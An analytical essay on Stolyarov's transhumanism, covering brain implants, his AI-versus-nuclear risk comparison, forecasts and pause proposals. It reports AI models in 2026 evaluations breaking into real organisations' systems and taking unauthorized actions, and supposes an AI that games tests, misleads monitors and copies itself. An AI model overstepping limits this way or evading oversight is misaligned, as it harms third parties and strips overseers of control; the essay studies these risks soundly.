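The Transhumanist Bill of Rights deals with a different inequality, between humans and other thinking beings. It is a party document, and Istvan wrote the first version before Stolyarov became chairman. Istvan took it to the U.S. Capitol in December 2015. *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism* (Fuller, 2016) reprints the six articles of that version. Party members later proposed and voted on additions, and the third version, from December 2018, has 43 articles.

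In Cato Unbound's *Becoming Transhuman* (2018), Istvan stresses that the original Transhumanist Bill of Rights covers "sentient artificial intelligences, cyborgs, and other advanced sapient life forms" as well as humans. The rights include an indefinite lifespan and morphological freedom, the freedom to change one's own body or intelligence as long as it harms nobody else. Later versions also cover genetically modified humans, digital intelligences and animals enhanced to think.

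The bill would therefore protect a conscious upload even if Stolyarov is right that it is a new person. He similarly says in the 2010 essay that reanimated people would deserve the same rights as the dead people they resemble. Deciding which machines are sentient would be a practical problem, because a machine without experience might sincerely claim to have it. The bill also has no legal force, and MercatorNet's *Do transhumanists need a bill of rights?* points out that no state has shown any interest in enforcing it.

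### Brain implants in 2026

Current brain implants most resemble the first step Stolyarov describes, in which a device works alongside the existing brain. Most new implants record brain signals, which software turns into commands. In *The Merge*, Ashlee Vance profiles Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Arbaugh can move a computer cursor by thought. Musk hopes such devices will eventually lead humans and machines to become one.

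China approved the first invasive brain-computer interface for clinical use in March 2026, according to Chu in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*. Neuracle's device controls an air-powered glove that helps people with spinal cord injuries in the neck grasp objects. By November, doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for it, the Chinese trade outlet 科技区角 reported in *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). About 120 people in China had had brain-computer implants of various kinds for more than a month.

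Neuralink has implanted its device in more than 30 people. According to Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, U.S. regulators let the company begin a pivotal trial in late November, the kind companies use to seek approval for sale. People with ALS, which gradually paralyses them, may be eligible. Another company, Synchron, had reported ten recipients a year earlier. Together these counts come to about 160 people, though they date from different times and leave out smaller companies and university trials. Older implants that stimulate the brain, mostly to control the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, are far more common.

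All these devices restore lost functions or treat disease. Paradromics is testing an implant that turns intended speech into digital communication. The company says it wants to "restore and enhance" human capabilities, but its study is about restoring communication. Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that one patient has used a single implant, made by the German company Cortec, both for therapy after a stroke and to control a computer. Neither use gives the patient abilities that healthy people lack.

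Healthy people would need a strong reason to accept brain surgery when they can already use a keyboard. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, lists neurological and wound complications around the time of surgery and warns that participants may lose functions they have come to depend on. The studies are small and long-term follow-up is incomplete, so Tu does not treat any design as generally safe.

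## Why he thinks AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons

Stolyarov's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons is the fifth of ten reasons he gave in *2022: The Year of the Great Filter* for thinking that humanity would never again face as much man-made danger as it did that year. Set out step by step, Stolyarov argues as follows:

1. Nuclear weapons are "dumb" and enormously destructive.
2. AI and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules, work in much more sophisticated ways.
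3. A path to disaster through these technologies would therefore have many more intervention points, stages at which people could still stop it.
4. Future AI and nanotechnology will be "smart", which will make them safer.
5. So they will never pose the same existential risk as nuclear weapons, the most dangerous technology "of all history, past and future".

He does not define "dumb" or "smart", but he probably means that a smart machine could in principle detect that something was wrong and stop. A warhead cannot detect that it was launched by mistake, and nobody can call back a ballistic missile in flight.

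The conclusion allows for AI that does serious harm short of extinction or permanent ruin. But the word "never" covers every AI anyone ever builds, including systems far more capable than their makers, and three sentences are little support for such a broad claim.

The Nevada Transhumanist Party, which he heads, makes a similar distinction. Its platform supports AI and nanotechnology but classes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as harmful. Since August 2020 the party has also opposed any weapon that can kill without a human command in each instance. This position is hard to reconcile with complete confidence in smart machines. A point where humans can intervene lasts only as long as people choose to keep it, and armies have a motive to remove human control if it slows a weapon down.

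### How people have stopped nuclear wars

People can also intervene on the path to nuclear war, because using the weapon is only the last step. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so.

In his 2023 conference slides, Stolyarov gives a more recent case. On 15 November 2022, a stray Ukrainian missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Many commentators blamed Russia and called for NATO to invoke Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The Biden administration investigated first, and the crisis passed, which makes this a good example of people breaking the chain. Stolyarov calls that day the most existentially dangerous in human history, but this is hard to accept, since few people would rank it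 above the worst day of the Cuban missile crisis.

The slides also include physicist Max Tegmark's October 2022 estimate of the chance of nuclear war. Tegmark put the chance of a Russian tactical nuclear strike at 30%, the chance of a forceful NATO response to it at 80%, and the chance of rapid escalation after that at 70%. Multiplying these gives 16.8%. The second and third figures are conditional on the previous step happening, so the calculation works even though the steps influence one another.

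The time available to intervene may be what separates AI from nuclear weapons, since both examples suggest that the number of intervention points does not. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, which leaves a president minutes to decide. Developers spend months training and testing an AI system, so they have far longer to notice a problem, at least before they release it.

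### Safety checks that fail together

More intervention points make a disaster less likely only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If five safety checks each fail 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). But if a single shared cause makes every check fail in 5% of cases, the risk of disaster becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001, or about 5%, which is 5,000 times higher. Five more checks of the same kind would barely reduce that risk.

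Engineers call this common-cause failure. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed flooded almost all the backup generators. Having many generators did not help, because most stood where the same water could reach them.

Critics of Stolyarov's view think that a capable AI with aims of its own could make several safeguards fail together. Developers test a system before release, monitor its behaviour, require human approval for risky actions and keep the ability to shut it down. Unlike a warhead, an AI that wanted something its developers would not allow would have a reason to defeat all of these safeguards. It might use its intelligence to behave well during tests, mislead the people monitoring it, persuade someone to approve its plans and copy itself to other computers.

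Intelligence would therefore make AI safer only if its aims were good. Nate Soares, who discussed the comparison with nuclear weapons on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), doubts that developers can ensure good aims. He argues that they "grow" AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody chooses exactly which drives a system develops.

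The 5% in the illustration is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Developers could lower it with checks that do not depend on the AI's honesty, such as physical control of the computers it needs. Someone who thinks a shared cause is very unlikely can still accept Stolyarov's conclusion. But thinking it unlikely is a judgement about what goals advanced AI will have and what it will be able to do, and he does not argue for that judgement in the essay.

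### The AI break-ins of 2026

Some of the best evidence on both sides comes from AI hacking tests that went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into the real systems of three organizations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

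In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. As is normal in such tests, they ran without the safeguards that come with released models. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

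This counts against the premise that smarter systems are safer. The models were smart enough to break into real companies, and they carried on despite evidence that the companies were real. The case also resembles a common-cause failure, because the same mistaken belief that the test was sealed off made it seem reasonable to run the models without safeguards and gave the models a reason to treat their targets as fake.

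A misconfiguration cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and that the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

Stolyarov could point out that people were still able to respond. Anthropic searched its records, published what it found and gave METR, an outside evaluator, wide access to investigate independently. But Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 test transcripts, had missed a fourth break-in. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

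People had time to respond partly because the damage was limited and the models left a readable record. An AI that hid its actions would be much harder to catch this way, so the incidents are only weak evidence that people could stop one trying to escape their control.

### Transhumanists who disagree

Stolyarov's own magazine, The Rational Argumentator, has published a direct challenge to his view. In an essay on mind uploading, Franco Cortese calls intelligence "a far greater source of existential and global catastrophic risk" than any technology it could use. He argues that an intelligent opponent can invent new weapons and find ways around any defence. He considers superintelligence (an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) far more dangerous than bioweapons or runaway nanotechnology.

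Cortese most fears AI that keeps rewriting itself to become more intelligent. He recommends gradual uploading, which means replacing the brain piece by piece, so that people can keep pace. In the summary that opens IEET's *Substrate Independence 101*, another version of the essay, he worries that an intelligence explosion will happen before humanity can "come along for the ride".

Cortese and Stolyarov otherwise agree on a good deal. Both think a person's mental processes must continue without a break, and Cortese says he would prefer biological life extension if self-improving AI were not a threat. He thinks even gradual uploading might produce a different person, but that surgeons could reduce that chance by replacing smaller pieces more slowly.

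That caution is a serious problem for his plan because, as Cortese concedes, an AI could probably modify itself faster than people could safely modify themselves. The people most careful to survive the procedure would fall behind first. He also admits that uploading could become an existential risk if one person or a small group did it before everyone else.

Publishing the essay does not commit Stolyarov to its argument. He might answer that people will merge with machines, so no separate superintelligence will outpace them. The AI systems of 2026 do not fit that prediction well, since they run in data centres and have become far more capable without being part of anyone's brain.

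In his campaign platform, Istvan also took the danger more seriously than Stolyarov does, naming AI as an existential risk alongside plagues, asteroids, climate change and nuclear war.

David Wood accepts that a singularity could come but wants people to steer it. In his 2022 book *The Singularity Principles*, he recommends that developers reject systems nobody can understand, maintain human oversight, and halt development if they cannot meet these standards. Wood relies on human intervention as much as Stolyarov does, but Stolyarov expects sophisticated technology to provide opportunities to intervene, while Wood thinks people must build them in beforehand.

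Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) summarizes a debate at an event held by Humanity Plus, a transhumanist organization. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence whose workings nobody understands, everyone will die. Anders Sandberg thought layered defences might provide approximate safety. His position is the closest of the four to Stolyarov's third premise. Max More warned that too much caution also does existential harm, and Natasha Vita-More favoured merging with AI over fearing it.

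*Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a conclusion like Stolyarov's for very different reasons. It argues that AI probably reduces total existential risk because the danger from nuclear weapons is already so high, and that artificial general intelligence could replace human political systems and end conflicts between human groups. Stolyarov's argument, however, depends on people being able to intervene, and handing politics to machines would take away many of their chances to do so.

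### How forecasters rank the two dangers

Most published estimates rate AI as more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction or permanent ruin. In a 2020 book, the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war (cited in New Space Economy, 2026). These figures are one person's judgements, and nobody can test them against a record of past extinctions.

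In 2022, the year of Stolyarov's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts how likely AI and nuclear weapons were to cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance at 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear weapons. The experts' medians were 3% and 0.55%. Experts saw much more danger from both, but each group thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

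The superforecasters did give nuclear weapons a higher chance than AI, 4% against about 2%, of causing a lesser catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. That partly supports Stolyarov, who was writing during a war that involved a nuclear power. But his claim is about existential risk, and a nuclear war might leave many survivors. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, which would still leave nearly three billion.

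### Whether the danger falls every year

Stolyarov also predicted that "existential risk will decline with each peaceful year from now on". Whether he is right matters because even a small annual risk adds up if it never falls. If the chance of extinction were 1% every year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. If it began at 1% and shrank by a twentieth each year, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 82%.

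The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that the risk from superintelligence could shrink like this. In an interview on The Great Simplification (2026), he said that controlling it would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, no matter how advanced the AI becomes or who hacks or misuses it. On this view, each improvement in AI renews the danger. Yampolskiy may be asking too much, since people can recover from many failures, but he is right that past success is little evidence that people can control a much more capable system.

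Stolyarov expected part of the decline to come from politics. He hoped that once Putin's regime atrophied, more humane leaders might begin to disarm Russia. The regime outlasted his 2025 date, and disarmament has gone backwards. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

He also expected the Transhuman Era to bring defences against both natural disasters and the unforeseen effects of new technologies. He has a good case on asteroids, since NASA crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022 and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. But nobody has a tested way to prevent a supervolcanic eruption. Even complete protection from natural disasters would do little to improve humanity's overall chances if Ord is right that man-made risks are about a thousand times greater than natural ones.

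The prediction applies only to peaceful years, and the war in Ukraine did not end in 2022, so nobody has had a fair chance to test it. In his 2023 slides, Stolyarov argued that COVID-19, though not an existential risk itself, made other existential risks more likely by weakening institutions and making people more tolerant of mass death. AI could similarly increase nuclear risk, for instance by helping someone hack an early-warning system, so the two dangers are less separate than his comparison implies.

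### Whether to pause AI

Stolyarov does not appear to have taken a public position on pausing AI, which other futurists have argued about since 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major laboratory paused. Tegmark, whose nuclear estimate Stolyarov cites, leads the institute.

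Kurzweil (2023), in *Statement from Ray Kurzweil*, explained why he had not signed. He thought "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague a test, and that those who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that refused. He also did not want to delay AI's benefits in medicine, education and renewable energy. His point about rivals is a strong objection to a voluntary pause, but a weaker one to a law or treaty that binds everyone.

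Later proposals have focused on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports on a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. In a one-sentence statement in 2023, the Center had ranked the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, a comparison Stolyarov had rejected in 2022.

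*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence under US law and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running. It defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. This is much broader than the usual definition and could cover systems that researchers already use. Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban and thinks a pause is not enough.

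Stolyarov's argument does not settle which of these he should support. He relies on people to stop a dangerous chain of events, and a pause is one way to do that. The Nevada party's platform is mixed on the question, since it encourages "every reasonable precaution" against existential risks but also calls for maximum freedom to innovate. Its preferred safeguard is to develop protective technologies.

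His hopes for longer lives would be a reason to oppose a broad pause, since AI that speeds up medical research could save people who would otherwise die waiting for treatments. That reason would be weaker against a ban limited to superintelligence if narrower systems could do the medical work. Cortese thinks people can overcome disease, scarcity and death without creating a superintelligence.
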